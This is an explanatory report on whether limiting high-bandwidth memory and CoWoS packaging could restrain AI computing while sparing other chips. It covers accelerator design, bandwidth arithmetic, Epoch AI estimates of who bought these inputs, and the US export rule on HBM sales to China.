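# Whether restricting high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging could restrain AI while sparing general computing

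## What HBM and CoWoS do, and the argument for restricting them

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thin memory chips that sits right beside the processor it serves. CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) is the method the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses to join processors and HBM stacks into one package. Almost every leading AI accelerator (a data-center chip designed mainly to train or run AI models) depends on both, while phones, PCs, cars and most ordinary servers use neither. Some people who want to slow AI down therefore propose limiting HBM and CoWoS, expecting AI computing to shrink while general computing, meaning everything else that uses chips, carries on much as before.

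### How an accelerator is put together

The word "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, which engineers call a die, or a finished package containing several dies. An accelerator is a package. The logic die in the middle does the arithmetic, and the HBM stacks beside it hold the AI model and feed it to the logic die. Both rest on an interposer, a thin layer with very dense wiring that connects them. The interposer rests on a substrate, a base with coarser wiring that carries power and signals between the interposer and the server's circuit board.

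Nvidia's B300, also called Blackwell Ultra, is a useful example because it and its successor, Rubin, make up most of Nvidia's 2026 output. It has eight HBM stacks and two logic dies. It has two logic dies because manufacturers cannot make a single one much larger than about 850 square millimeters, according to the research institute Epoch AI. A designer who wants more silicon has to put several dies side by side and wire them together. TSMC assembles the B300 with CoWoS-L, a variant of CoWoS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*.

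To make an HBM stack, the maker etches tiny holes through ordinary-looking memory dies and fills them with metal. These through-silicon vias carry power and data up and down the stack, which usually has eight or twelve memory layers on top of a base die. The stack then needs more than a thousand wires to reach the adjacent processor. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, point out that neither a circuit board nor a package substrate can hold wires that close together, which is why an interposer is needed. The wires also have to be short, to save time and energy, so the stacks must touch the edge of the logic die. Only two of the die's four edges are free for memory, so makers add capacity by building taller stacks.

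HBM and CoWoS are therefore close to being a single bottleneck. An HBM stack cannot deliver its bandwidth without an interposer, and much of the interposer's purpose is to connect stacks. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the constraint as a packaging problem as much as a memory one, and finds that shortages of both have repeatedly limited how many accelerators the industry could build.

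Few firms do any of this. TSMC fabricates the logic dies for the leading American designers and also does the packaging. Three companies, SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, control 97 percent of the world's HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). SK hynix had the largest share of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, though Jie's *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (2026) put Samsung at 33 percent and rising. A wider group of firms makes substrates, including Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan. Ordinary server processors also need substrates, so substrates are a poor target for a narrow restriction.

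### Why bandwidth matters

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can read from or write to its memory each second. An ordinary server gets its bandwidth from DDR5 modules plugged into the circuit board. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives figures for both DDR5 and HBM. HBM has higher bandwidth mostly because it has more data lines. HBM3E, the generation in the B300, has 1,024 per stack, compared with 64 per DDR5 channel.

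- One HBM3E stack: 1,024 lines × 9.8 gigabits per second ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1,254 gigabytes per second (GB/s)
- One DDR5-6400 channel: 64 lines × 6.4 gigabits per second ÷ 8 bits per byte = 51 GB/s

That is a ratio of about 24, mostly because there are sixteen times as many lines; each line is only about one and a half times as fast. The 9.8 gigabits is a maximum for the generation, and Micron's *High-bandwidth memory* lists the company's HBM3E at over 9.2. Nvidia runs the lines slower still, so the B300 gets 8 terabytes per second (TB/s) from its eight stacks, or about 1 TB/s each. Matching the full 8 TB/s with DDR5 would take 156 channels, and there is no practical way to run that many into one package.

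How much this matters depends on the work. A processor can be short of arithmetic or short of data, and engineers estimate which with a rule they call the roofline model. In the form that OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* uses, it is one line:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

A program that does a lot of arithmetic on each byte it fetches is limited by the processor's peak arithmetic speed, so faster memory won't speed it up. When a program does little arithmetic per byte, the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives.

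Language models do both kinds of work. A model first reads the prompt, a stage called prefill, and can process all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) at the same time. Then, in a stage called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token in either stage, the chip does roughly two operations with each of the model's weights, a multiplication and an addition. In a common 8-bit format, a weight takes up one byte. So when decoding a single conversation, the chip does only about two operations with each byte it fetches, while in prefill it uses each byte for every token in the prompt.

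Nvidia rates the B300 at 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second (without a shortcut that skips zeros) and 8 trillion bytes per second. Counting only the reading of weights, the formula gives:

| Work on one B300 | Operations per byte read | Bandwidth × operations per byte (trillion per second) | Attainable speed (trillion per second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 conversation | 2 | 16 | 16 | 0.3% |
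| Decode, 64 conversations at once | 128 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 20% |
| Prefill, one 2,000-token prompt | 4,000 | 32,000 | 5,000 | 100% |

The crossover is at 5,000 ÷ 8 = 625 operations per byte. Serving many conversations together moves decode toward it, because the chip can use each weight for all of them before fetching the next. By this calculation, about 313 simultaneous conversations would keep the arithmetic units busy.

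In practice, however, the model must also reread the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for all earlier tokens, to write each new token, and every conversation has its own cache. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, shows that, in general, when each item in a batch brings its own data, operations per byte stay at about two however large the batch grows.

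The caches also take up space. Suppose a model has 200 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. The weights fill 200 of the B300's 288 gigabytes. If each conversation's cache needs one gigabyte, 88 conversations fit, far short of 313. At every step, the chip then needs 36 milliseconds to read all 288 gigabytes but only about 7 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. The sizes are invented, but the pattern is typical, and Patel and colleagues describe most language-model serving as limited by bandwidth.

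Suppose a shortage of HBM led a designer to put four stacks on the chip instead of eight. Bandwidth would fall to 4 TB/s and, by the same formula, decode would run at half speed. Prefill on the 2,000-token prompt would not slow down, because 4 × 4,000 is still well above 5,000. (The chip would also hold half as much, so the 200-billion-weight model would need two chips.) A limit on HBM therefore slows decode most and prefill least.

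Training can be limited by either arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. Pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, does more arithmetic per byte and is more often limited by arithmetic speed, as Patel and colleagues note. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from how they score, is largely decode. It has become central to improving models, so scarce bandwidth now slows training as well as use. The spread of reasoning models, which write long intermediate text before they answer, also makes bandwidth more important.

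Memory bandwidth has not been catching up with arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth grew 17-fold. In the latest generation, the change depends on the precision used. Nvidia lists Rubin at 19.2 TB/s from HBM4, the next generation of stacks, and 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which raises the crossover from 625 to about 911 operations per byte. In the coarser 4-bit format, the crossover barely changes, from 1,875 to about 1,823.

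### From gaming cards to data centers

HBM was first used in graphics cards for gamers. The chip designer AMD began work on stacked memory in the mid-2000s, and its partner SK hynix produced the first HBM chip in December 2013. The first processor to use it, AMD's Fiji, had four stacks on a silicon interposer. AMD introduced Fiji in June 2015 and sold it in Radeon Fury cards, as 3D InCites reported at the time. Nvidia followed in April 2016 with the Tesla P100, a data-center processor. Over the next several years HBM became nearly essential in high-end AI chips, while gaming cards mostly stayed with cheaper graphics memory. The tie between HBM and AI therefore reflects the market of the past decade, and nothing in the technology limits HBM to AI. If HBM became cheap, or if another product came to need that much bandwidth, the tie would loosen, and a rule written around today's buyers could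 end up affecting different ones.

### Four premises

The case for restricting HBM and CoWoS rests on four claims:

1. AI takes nearly all of the input, so a cut in supply falls on AI.
2. AI chips cannot do well without it, so designers cannot simply leave it out.
3. Few firms make it, so governments can enforce a limit.
4. Restricting it does not disturb the supply of other chips.

AI takes a larger share of the supply of HBM and CoWoS than of the more obvious targets for restriction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took most of both in 2025, but only about 11 percent of leading-edge logic wafers, the silicon disks that carry the most advanced processor dies. The rest of those wafers went to phones, PCs, network equipment and other products.

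A cap on factory capacity would therefore mainly hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. Their share of the loss could easily exceed their share of the wafers, since accelerator designers can, as Epoch AI notes, get more wafers by outbidding other customers. Suppose the world produces 100 wafers, of which AI takes 11, and a cap cuts the total to 80. If AI buyers pay enough to keep their 11, everyone else drops from 89 to 69, a loss of more than a fifth. A government could try to ration wafers by purpose, but it would then have to judge the purpose of every advanced design that a foundry makes. AI's share of these wafers is growing as Rubin moves to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, and the gap between AI's share and everyone else's will narrow if that continues.

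Restricting lithography machines, which print the circuits on the wafers, would be even less selective. The most advanced ones all come from one Dutch company, ASML, which makes them attractive to control, but they also print phone processors and, increasingly, memory. Restricting them would also take longer to have an effect, because machines already in factories keep printing for years after sales of new ones stop. Every new accelerator needs new HBM and interposer area, so a limit on those would start to reduce production once stocks ran out. No limit on inputs would affect the accelerators already running in data centers.

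The arithmetic above implies that AI chips need HBM, at least for decode, and buyers' behavior supports this. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose about 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025, while the price of DDR4, an older kind of ordinary memory, fell to roughly half between 2022 and 2025. Designers kept buying HBM anyway. Still, the need for HBM is a matter of degree. An accelerator with slower memory can be quite good at prefill, and software that reads fewer bytes per token, or shares each byte among more tokens, gets more out of the same bandwidth. Chips need CoWoS for its dense wiring between dies, but TSMC's method may not be the only way to provide that.

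Enforcement looks easier for HBM than for almost anything else in the industry. Competitive HBM is made in a handful of facilities in East Asia, according to *High Bandwidth Memory*, a primer from the research organization RAND (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026). The makers also produce the stacks separately from the logic dies and hand them over for packaging, so an inspector could count them between factories.

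HBM is hard for newcomers to make because a fault in one layer can ruin a whole stack. If each bond between layers succeeds 99 percent of the time, all twelve bonds in a stack succeed only about 89 percent of the time, and other defects lower that figure further. The bonding machines are another chokepoint. The Korean firm Hanmi had a near monopoly on them in April 2025, when it pulled its service engineers out of SK hynix's plants in a dispute over orders. Patel and colleagues judged that SK hynix was within months, perhaps weeks, of being unable to ship its main products. SK hynix placed a small order and the engineers came back. For a regulator, this is encouraging evidence that few parties would need to cooperate, but the number may not stay small. China's CXMT already makes older generations of HBM, and a lasting shortage would reward anyone else who learned how.

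The claim about other chips is the weakest of the four. HBM and conventional memory, the kind in phones and PCs, both start as wafers of DRAM, the standard type of working memory. A factory can convert a line from one to the other, mainly by adding the tools that make the vertical connections. AI Frontiers attributes much of an estimated 50 percent rise in DRAM prices in the last quarter of 2025 to memory makers shifting production toward HBM. This link helps the case for restriction, because makers that had to produce less HBM could use some of those wafers for conventional memory instead. Restriction would more clearly hurt non-AI products that use HBM themselves, including some supercomputers.

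### Restraint on everyone and denial to a rival

Restricting HBM can mean limiting the total amount of AI computing in the world, whoever owns it, or denying HBM to a particular country while leaving everyone else free to buy it. The American export rule of December 2024, which stops sales of HBM to China, is the second kind of policy, and AI Frontiers argues for tightening it to hold back a competitor.

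Blocking a country from buying high-bandwidth memory can succeed completely and still remove very little AI computing from the world, because the stacks go to other customers. Epoch AI found that after the rule closed off the Chinese market, the four American designers increased their purchases until they were taking nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025. That helps keep the United States ahead but does not slow AI as a whole.

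Denial and a worldwide limit also create different incentives. Under denial, memory makers lose one market but can sell the same output elsewhere as long as HBM is scarce. A worldwide limit would eliminate those sales, and the governments of South Korea, Taiwan and the United States would have to impose that loss on some of their most valuable companies. More companies would also look for substitutes. The pressure to build good accelerators without HBM now falls mostly on Chinese firms, which work with less advanced factories, but a limit on everyone would put the same pressure on Nvidia, Google and TSMC. The whole industry could therefore probably do more without HBM, if it had to, than China has managed so far.

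## Who bought HBM, packaging and advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025

The claim that AI takes nearly all of the world's HBM and CoWoS rests largely on Epoch AI's estimates of what four chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) bought. No company publishes these figures. Chip designers report revenue by business line, TSMC reports it by manufacturing process, and memory makers disclose HBM sales only occasionally. Epoch AI uses such disclosures to estimate the four designers' share of supply in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

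### From chip sales to parts

Each share is the quantity of parts that the four designers used, divided by the world's supply.

To estimate use, Epoch AI starts with the number of accelerators each designer sold in a quarter, which it infers mostly from revenue. The parts go into a chip well before the sale, though. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before, and that the HBM and the logic die enter packaging about eight weeks before. It therefore assigns two-thirds of the HBM and CoWoS behind each quarter's sales to the previous quarter. Amazon makes a simple example. Epoch AI puts its volume of Trainium2 accelerators at 335,000 in the last quarter of 2025 and projects 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026. The HBM and packaging that Amazon used in the last quarter of 2025 then come to:

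(1/3 × 335,000) + (2/3 × 390,000) ≈ 372,000 accelerators' worth

Sales figures leave out chips that a designer has built but not sold. American export restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, accelerators made for the Chinese market, and Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year. Epoch AI adds these chips to its count. It estimates the number of chips in the rest of Nvidia's and AMD's stock by dividing the value on the balance sheet by the cost of the parts in one chip.

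The next step turns chips into parts. For HBM, which Epoch AI measures in dollars, the formula is:

HBM used = accelerators × gigabytes per accelerator × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield is the fraction of packages that survive assembly. It matters because when a package fails, the memory in it is lost too. The formula for logic wafers works the same way, using the number of dies per wafer and the fraction that are good.

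The supply figures are firmest for logic wafers. TSMC took in $8.01 billion from 3-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At about $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and since TSMC has roughly 90 percent of the world's capacity, the world total is about 445,000. For HBM, Epoch AI takes Micron's estimates of the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and divides them by quarter using suppliers' sales and market shares.

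CoWoS is harder to estimate because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI takes analysts' estimates of monthly capacity at the end of each year (35,000 to 40,000 wafers for 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025) and draws a straight line between them.

Almost every number in this chain is uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a value from every range and calculates the shares, 10,000 times. Epoch AI publishes the median result and the interval that contains 90 percent of the results. This interval reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not about the structure of the model. For example, the model assumes that TSMC's capacity grew in a straight line, so the interval doesn't account for the possibility that it grew in jumps.

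### Why the published shares differ

Epoch AI has published somewhat different estimates of the four designers' share in 2025. Its summary for the whole year put their share at over 90 percent of both HBM and CoWoS. Its May 2026 announcement put their share of CoWoS at 80 to 85 percent after a peak early in the year, and its current methodology puts it at 87 percent.

| Epoch AI publication | Period | HBM | CoWoS | 3–5 nm logic wafers |
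|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual summary | 2025, with supply shifted back to allow for production lags | over 90% | over 90% | about 12% |
| May 2026 announcement | Separate quarters | nearly all in the second half of 2025 | 80–85% after early 2025 | about 11% |
| Current methodology | Calendar 2025 | about 90% | about 87% | about 10% |

Most of the disagreement over CoWoS comes from the choice of months. The annual summary compares chips made for sale in 2025 with packaging capacity from about eight weeks earlier, so it includes the end of 2024, when capacity was small, and leaves out the end of 2025, when it was largest. Supply over that period was between 580,000 and 625,000 wafers. For calendar 2025, Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia (377,000 wafers, or 58.5 percent) imply a supply of about 644,000, of which 87 percent is 560,000. The same 560,000 wafers are 90 to 97 percent of the smaller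 supply.

The four designers took 98 percent of CoWoS in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025, then 83, 86 and 84 percent in the next three quarters as TSMC's new packaging lines opened. Their average share for 2025 was therefore above 85 percent, although their share had fallen below that by the end of the year.

Logic wafers follow the same pattern. The annual summary allows 16 weeks between wafer and sale, so its supply window runs from roughly September 2024 through August 2025 and covers 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. Calendar 2025 had about 3.8 million. The number of wafers that makes up 10 percent of the calendar 2025 supply would be 11 to 12 percent of the supply in the earlier window. Epoch AI also changed its assumption about the share of Nvidia's half-built chips that had reached packaging, from half in the annual summary to 70 percent in the current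 methodology. The May announcement still differs from the methodology, giving 11 percent for 2024 and 2025, while the methodology now has 7 percent for 2024 and 10 percent for 2025. Epoch AI updated the data files in July 2026, so a revision may explain this remaining difference.

The four designers' share of HBM moved in the opposite direction from their share of CoWoS, rising from about 66 percent in 2024 to 90 percent in 2025 and 97 percent in the last quarter of that year. Nvidia's share alone rose from 46 to 69 percent, partly because a B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM and the H100 had 80. The 97 percent may be too high, because Epoch AI assigns all of Nvidia's half-built chips to that quarter, although Nvidia counted them on January 26, nearly four weeks after the quarter ended. Some of that HBM probably belongs to 2026.

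### The unassigned remainder

Epoch AI's count understates AI's share of HBM because it leaves out accelerators from Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Groq, Huawei, Cambricon and others. Their purchases fall into the other 10 percent, a row called "Other" that also includes idle capacity, parts in suppliers' warehouses and error, so that row does not measure general computing's share. In the last quarter of 2024, it held 36 percent of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers stocking up before the American export rule bought between $1.3 billion and $1.7 billion of HBM from Samsung in December alone, so at least half of the "Other" row that quarter was probably AI too.

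Epoch AI's estimate of 10 to 12 percent also understates AI's share of advanced logic wafers, because it counts only the dies inside accelerators from four firms. An AI data center also needs host processors and network chips, many of them made on the same advanced processes.

Measuring HBM by value, by contrast, may somewhat overstate AI's share of gigabytes, because newer generations cost more per gigabyte and the leading accelerators use the newest.

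Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. TrendForce, a market research firm, put the four designers' share of HBM by value in 2025 at 95 percent, compared with Epoch AI's 90 percent. JP Morgan estimated 52,000 CoWoS wafers for AMD, compared with Epoch AI's 55,000. The gap is wider for Google, at 96,000 wafers from JP Morgan and 81,000 from Epoch AI, but JP Morgan's figure may include other customers of Broadcom, Google's chip partner. The agreement on CoWoS is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI takes some of its capacity figures from SemiWiki, an industry site, and then checks its results against SemiWiki's shares, which would not reveal an error in those capacity figures.

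Epoch AI thinks that some of the unassigned CoWoS capacity was idle while TSMC was adding lines. If so, a limit that removed 5 or 10 percent of CoWoS capacity in late 2025 could have stopped very few accelerators, because it would have removed idle capacity first. HBM had no comparable spare capacity in the second half of 2025, when SK hynix and Micron had sold out for the year, so the same percentage cut would have had an effect almost at once.

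### Who loses when supply falls

Suppose a government cuts the supply of an input by a fraction c, and every buyer loses the same fraction of its purchases. If AI's share of the input is s, AI loses c × s of the original supply and everyone else loses c × (1 − s). Dividing one by the other removes c:

units lost elsewhere for each unit AI loses = (1 − s) / s

If AI buys 90 percent of HBM, a proportional cut takes about 0.11 units from other buyers for every unit it takes from AI. For CoWoS, with AI's share at 87 percent, the ratio is 0.15. For 3–5 nanometer wafers, it is 7.3 if AI's share is 12 percent and 9 if it is 10 percent. Whichever Epoch AI figure is used, a proportional cut in wafers takes dozens of times more from other buyers, per unit AI loses, than a proportional cut in HBM.

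The formula counts parts, though, and doesn't measure how much buyers needed them. A wafer holds several hundred phone processors or dozens of accelerator dies, and there is no obvious way to decide how many phone processors should count as one accelerator die.

AI designers can outbid other customers for wafers, so the assumption that everyone loses the same fraction is a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that logic made up 13 percent of an AI chip's component cost in the last quarter of 2025, and memory made up 63 percent. TechNode (2026) reported that TSMC planned to raise 3-nanometer prices by up to 15 percent in the second half of 2026. An increase of 15 percent would add about 2 percent to the component cost of an average accelerator.

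In the extreme case, AI buyers outbid everyone else and keep their full supply until the other buyers have none left. The table compares this case with proportional sharing, starting from 100 units of supply.

| Input and AI's share | Units cut | Proportional: AI loses | Proportional: others lose | AI outbids: AI loses | AI outbids: others lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, 90% | 20 | 18 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
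| HBM, 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| 3–5 nm wafers, 12% | 20 | 2.4 | 17.6 | 0 | 20 |
| 3–5 nm wafers, 12% | 50 | 6 | 44 | 0 | 50 |

Restricting advanced wafers would be a very poor way to restrain AI while sparing general computing. A government could cut the world's output of advanced processors by up to 88 percent without removing a single AI accelerator.

HBM also looks worse than the simple ratio suggested. The first 10 units of any cut come entirely from the smaller buyers, so a mild restriction could hurt scientific supercomputers without affecting Nvidia. Every further unit comes from AI, so a deep cut in HBM is more selective than a shallow one. A government could also reserve some HBM for the small buyers, which would be far easier than rationing advanced wafers by purpose.

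Real allocation falls somewhere between the two cases. Memory makers sell much of their HBM under contracts with negotiated prices, and TSMC does not auction its wafers, though it currently favors AI. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes AI customers as having clear priority over consumer electronics, because their large dies and complex packages bring in more money and they account for most of TSMC's growth. Apple is a partial exception. It paid TSMC more than $23 billion in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, and for over a decade it was the only customer able to finance new capacity in advance. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who say that Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced capacity. Under a cap on wafers, makers of cheaper phones and PCs would probably lose supply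 first, and Apple much later.

### AI's growing share of 3-nanometer wafers

Until 2025, phones and PCs accounted for most of TSMC's 3-nanometer output. Apple alone probably used more of these wafers than Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together used for accelerators. In 2026 the main accelerator families moved to the same process: Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and much of AMD's line. Chiam and colleagues forecast in March that AI would use just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

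If those forecasts are right, a proportional cut in 3-nanometer wafers would make other buyers lose about 0.7 wafers for each wafer AI lost in 2026, and 0.16 in 2027. The 2027 ratio is nearly the same as the ratio for CoWoS in 2025.

The forecasts are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10 to 12 percent. Chiam and colleagues include host processors and network chips, which Epoch AI leaves out, and they cover only the 3-nanometer process, where AI is now concentrated. Their forecast that AI will take 86 percent in 2027 is also somewhat at odds with SemiAnalysis's own study of Apple and TSMC, which forecasts that Nvidia will overtake Apple in 3-nanometer wafers only by the last quarter of that year. If AI took 86 percent, Apple would have to share the other 14 percent with every other maker of phone and PC processors, and Nvidia should pass it much sooner.

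No measured share for 2026 is available to settle this. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* still covered only the period through 2025. TSMC's accounts offer only indirect evidence. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the 3-nanometer process rose from 30 to 33 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, 5-nanometer fell from 33 to 28 percent, and 2-nanometer rose from 3 to 8 percent. The second-quarter figures come from TSMC (2026) and the third-quarter figures from 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of the company's earnings call. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips along with processors for PCs and ordinary servers, reached 68 percent of TSMC's revenue, up from 58 percent in 2025, while smartphones fell from 29 to 21 percent.

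These figures give a rough minimum for AI's share of all advanced wafers. In the third quarter, the 3-nanometer process brought in 48 percent of TSMC's revenue from processes of 5 nanometers and below (33 out of 69). If AI took just under 60 percent of that and nothing from the other two processes, its share of the total would be about 28 percent. The true figure is surely higher, because Nvidia still makes Blackwell on a version of the 5-nanometer process, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. Even at 28 percent, a proportional cut would take about 2.6 units from other buyers for each unit it took from AI, compared with 7 to 9 in 2025. A limit on factory capacity has become much more selective in a year, but it is still far less selective than a limit on HBM.

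Part of the shift in 3-nanometer production comes from phone processors moving to a newer process. Liu (2026), in *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy*, reports that the large makers of phone processors began moving some flagship models to 2 nanometers in 2026, partly to secure capacity. A cap on 3-nanometer wafers alone would spare those models, but it would be hard to keep separate from other production because TSMC is already converting 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer wafers. A cap broad enough to stop such conversions would have to cover the other processes, including those used for phones.

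정 (2026), in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, reports that TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity was 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and is set to reach 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by the middle of 2027. Chen still found shortages of 3-nanometer, 2-nanometer and CoWoS capacity in September 2026.

Advanced wafers are scarce, but AI chip designers can draw on those meant for phones. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometer wafers planned for phones in 2026 to accelerators would yield about 700,000 more Rubins, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. Each extra Rubin would also need 288 gigabytes of HBM, so a binding limit on HBM would still restrict production however many wafers AI buyers took from phones.

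## The US restriction on HBM exports to China since December 2024

Since December 2024, memory makers anywhere in the world have needed a US license to sell HBM stacks to Chinese companies, and US policy is to deny it. No government has tried to cut the world's total supply of HBM, so this restriction is the closest test so far of the idea. It gives some evidence on whether a legal definition can separate HBM from ordinary memory, and on how much AI computing a country loses when its HBM supply stops.

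### How the rule defines HBM

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency in the US Commerce Department, issued the rule on December 2, 2024, and gave companies until December 31 to comply with the parts on HBM. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) uses a measure called memory bandwidth density:

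memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack (square millimeters)

The control applies to any DRAM with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimeter, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard. BIS limited bandwidth density rather than bandwidth alone because a chip designer could have avoided a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks, each under the limit, at little extra cost.

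The threshold falls in a wide gap between HBM and other memory. An HBM stack covers roughly 110 square millimeters, so the control starts at about 220 GB/s per stack. An HBM3E stack supplies 1,254 GB/s, or about 11 GB/s per square millimeter, which is more than five times the threshold. A whole DDR5 channel supplies 51 GB/s, so it would stay below 0.5 GB/s per square millimeter even if all its chips fitted into the area of one stack. BIS found that every HBM stack in production exceeded the limit. A government that wanted to restrict HBM worldwide could copy this definition almost unchanged, and it would not cover the memory in today's phones and PCs.

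The license requirement covers shipments to China, Macau and other places under an American arms embargo, and shipments to companies headquartered there, wherever they operate. BIS presumes it will deny applications for Chinese companies and approve those for foreign companies working in China. Most HBM comes from South Korea, but American law also applies to foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools. In another part of the rule, BIS presumes that any integrated circuit has passed through at least one American tool.

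The HBM control doesn't apply to HBM already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Only the controls on finished chips apply. Attaching a stack to a small controller die doesn't avoid the HBM control, because BIS still counts the result as HBM. In 2024 the controls on finished chips depended on arithmetic speed, both in total and relative to die area, so a chip with a lot of HBM but modest arithmetic speed could still go to China. Nvidia sold one such chip, the H20, to China until the US government restricted it in April 2025.

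This treatment follows from BIS's aim of slowing China's efforts to build its own accelerators, which relied on imported HBM. A finished American accelerator doesn't help China build them. A government trying to limit total AI computing would have no reason to treat the same eight stacks differently before and after packaging.

### Tools for making stacks

The rule also covers two kinds of etching machine, because a ban on selling stacks would achieve little for long if Chinese firms could buy the equipment to make them. One kind makes the holes for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in a stack. BIS restricts machines that can etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 microns a minute, with less than 2 percent variation. The other kind removes silicon from the back of a wafer after grinding, to expose the ends of the vias.

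The limits on speed and uniformity target mass production. A laboratory could make a working stack with slower machines, but a factory would struggle to make millions of stacks with them. BIS believes the ten-to-one ratio separates the vias in advanced packaging from those in older products.

BIS also changed its definition of advanced DRAM, which helps determine which Chinese memory factories can receive American equipment. The old definition depended on the spacing of features on the die, so a manufacturer could stack dies to fit more memory into the same area without meeting it. The new definition covers memory with cells smaller than 0.0019 square microns or with more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter of footprint. A 16-gigabyte stack with a footprint of 110 square millimeters has about 1.2 gigabits per square millimeter, four times the threshold.

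The controls still leave much of the stacking process open. Epoch AI checked the main steps in 2026:

| Step | Under export control? |
|---|---|
| Etching the vias | Partly: Lam Research's machines are, Tokyo Electron's are not |
| Filling the vias with metal | Yes |
| Thinning the wafers | To a limited extent |
| Cutting wafers into dies | No |
| Holding and aligning thin wafers | No |
| Bonding wafers or dies together | No |
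| Inspecting the bonds | No |

Epoch AI compiled this list to study hybrid bonding, a newer method that joins copper pads directly. HBM makers have mostly used tiny solder bumps instead, but the steps before bonding are largely the same. Chinese firms seem to be buying while they can. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of hybrid bonding machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, though this is probably due as much to processor stacking as to memory.

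### The exception for slower memory

The same rule created a way to ship some HBM to China without a license. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, in the version dated February 2025, works as follows:

1. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a close ally, and the memory must have a density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter.
2. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the stacks directly. Sales to distributors do not qualify, and neither do sales to companies that other rules bar from receiving HBM.
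3. The seller must ship the stacks straight to the packaging site. In China, the site cannot be a plant that also produces advanced chips.
4. An American or allied packaging company must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the result to the designer. Any other packaging company must send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the stacks in them before forwarding the chips.
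5. If that count differs from the number shipped by more than 1 percent, the seller must explain the difference before sending on the chips or shipping more HBM to the same designer or site. A seller who cannot explain it must report to BIS within 60 days of finding it.
6. The finished chip must stay below BIS's performance thresholds for advanced computing chips.

Suppose a Chinese company designs a network chip with two HBM stacks and orders 20,000 stacks for 10,000 chips. A Korean memory maker ships the stacks to a Chinese packaging company, gets the finished chips back and counts the stacks in them. If more than 200 are missing, the chips cannot go to the designer until someone has accounted for the missing stacks. Assembly failures alone could exceed that limit. If 3 percent of packages fail, 600 stacks never reach a finished chip, and the memory maker would need evidence, perhaps the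 broken packages, that nobody had diverted them.

An advantage of using the exception to spare non-AI products is that nobody has to judge what a buyer intends. An inspector can instead measure a stack's bandwidth, count the stacks and test the finished chip's arithmetic speed.

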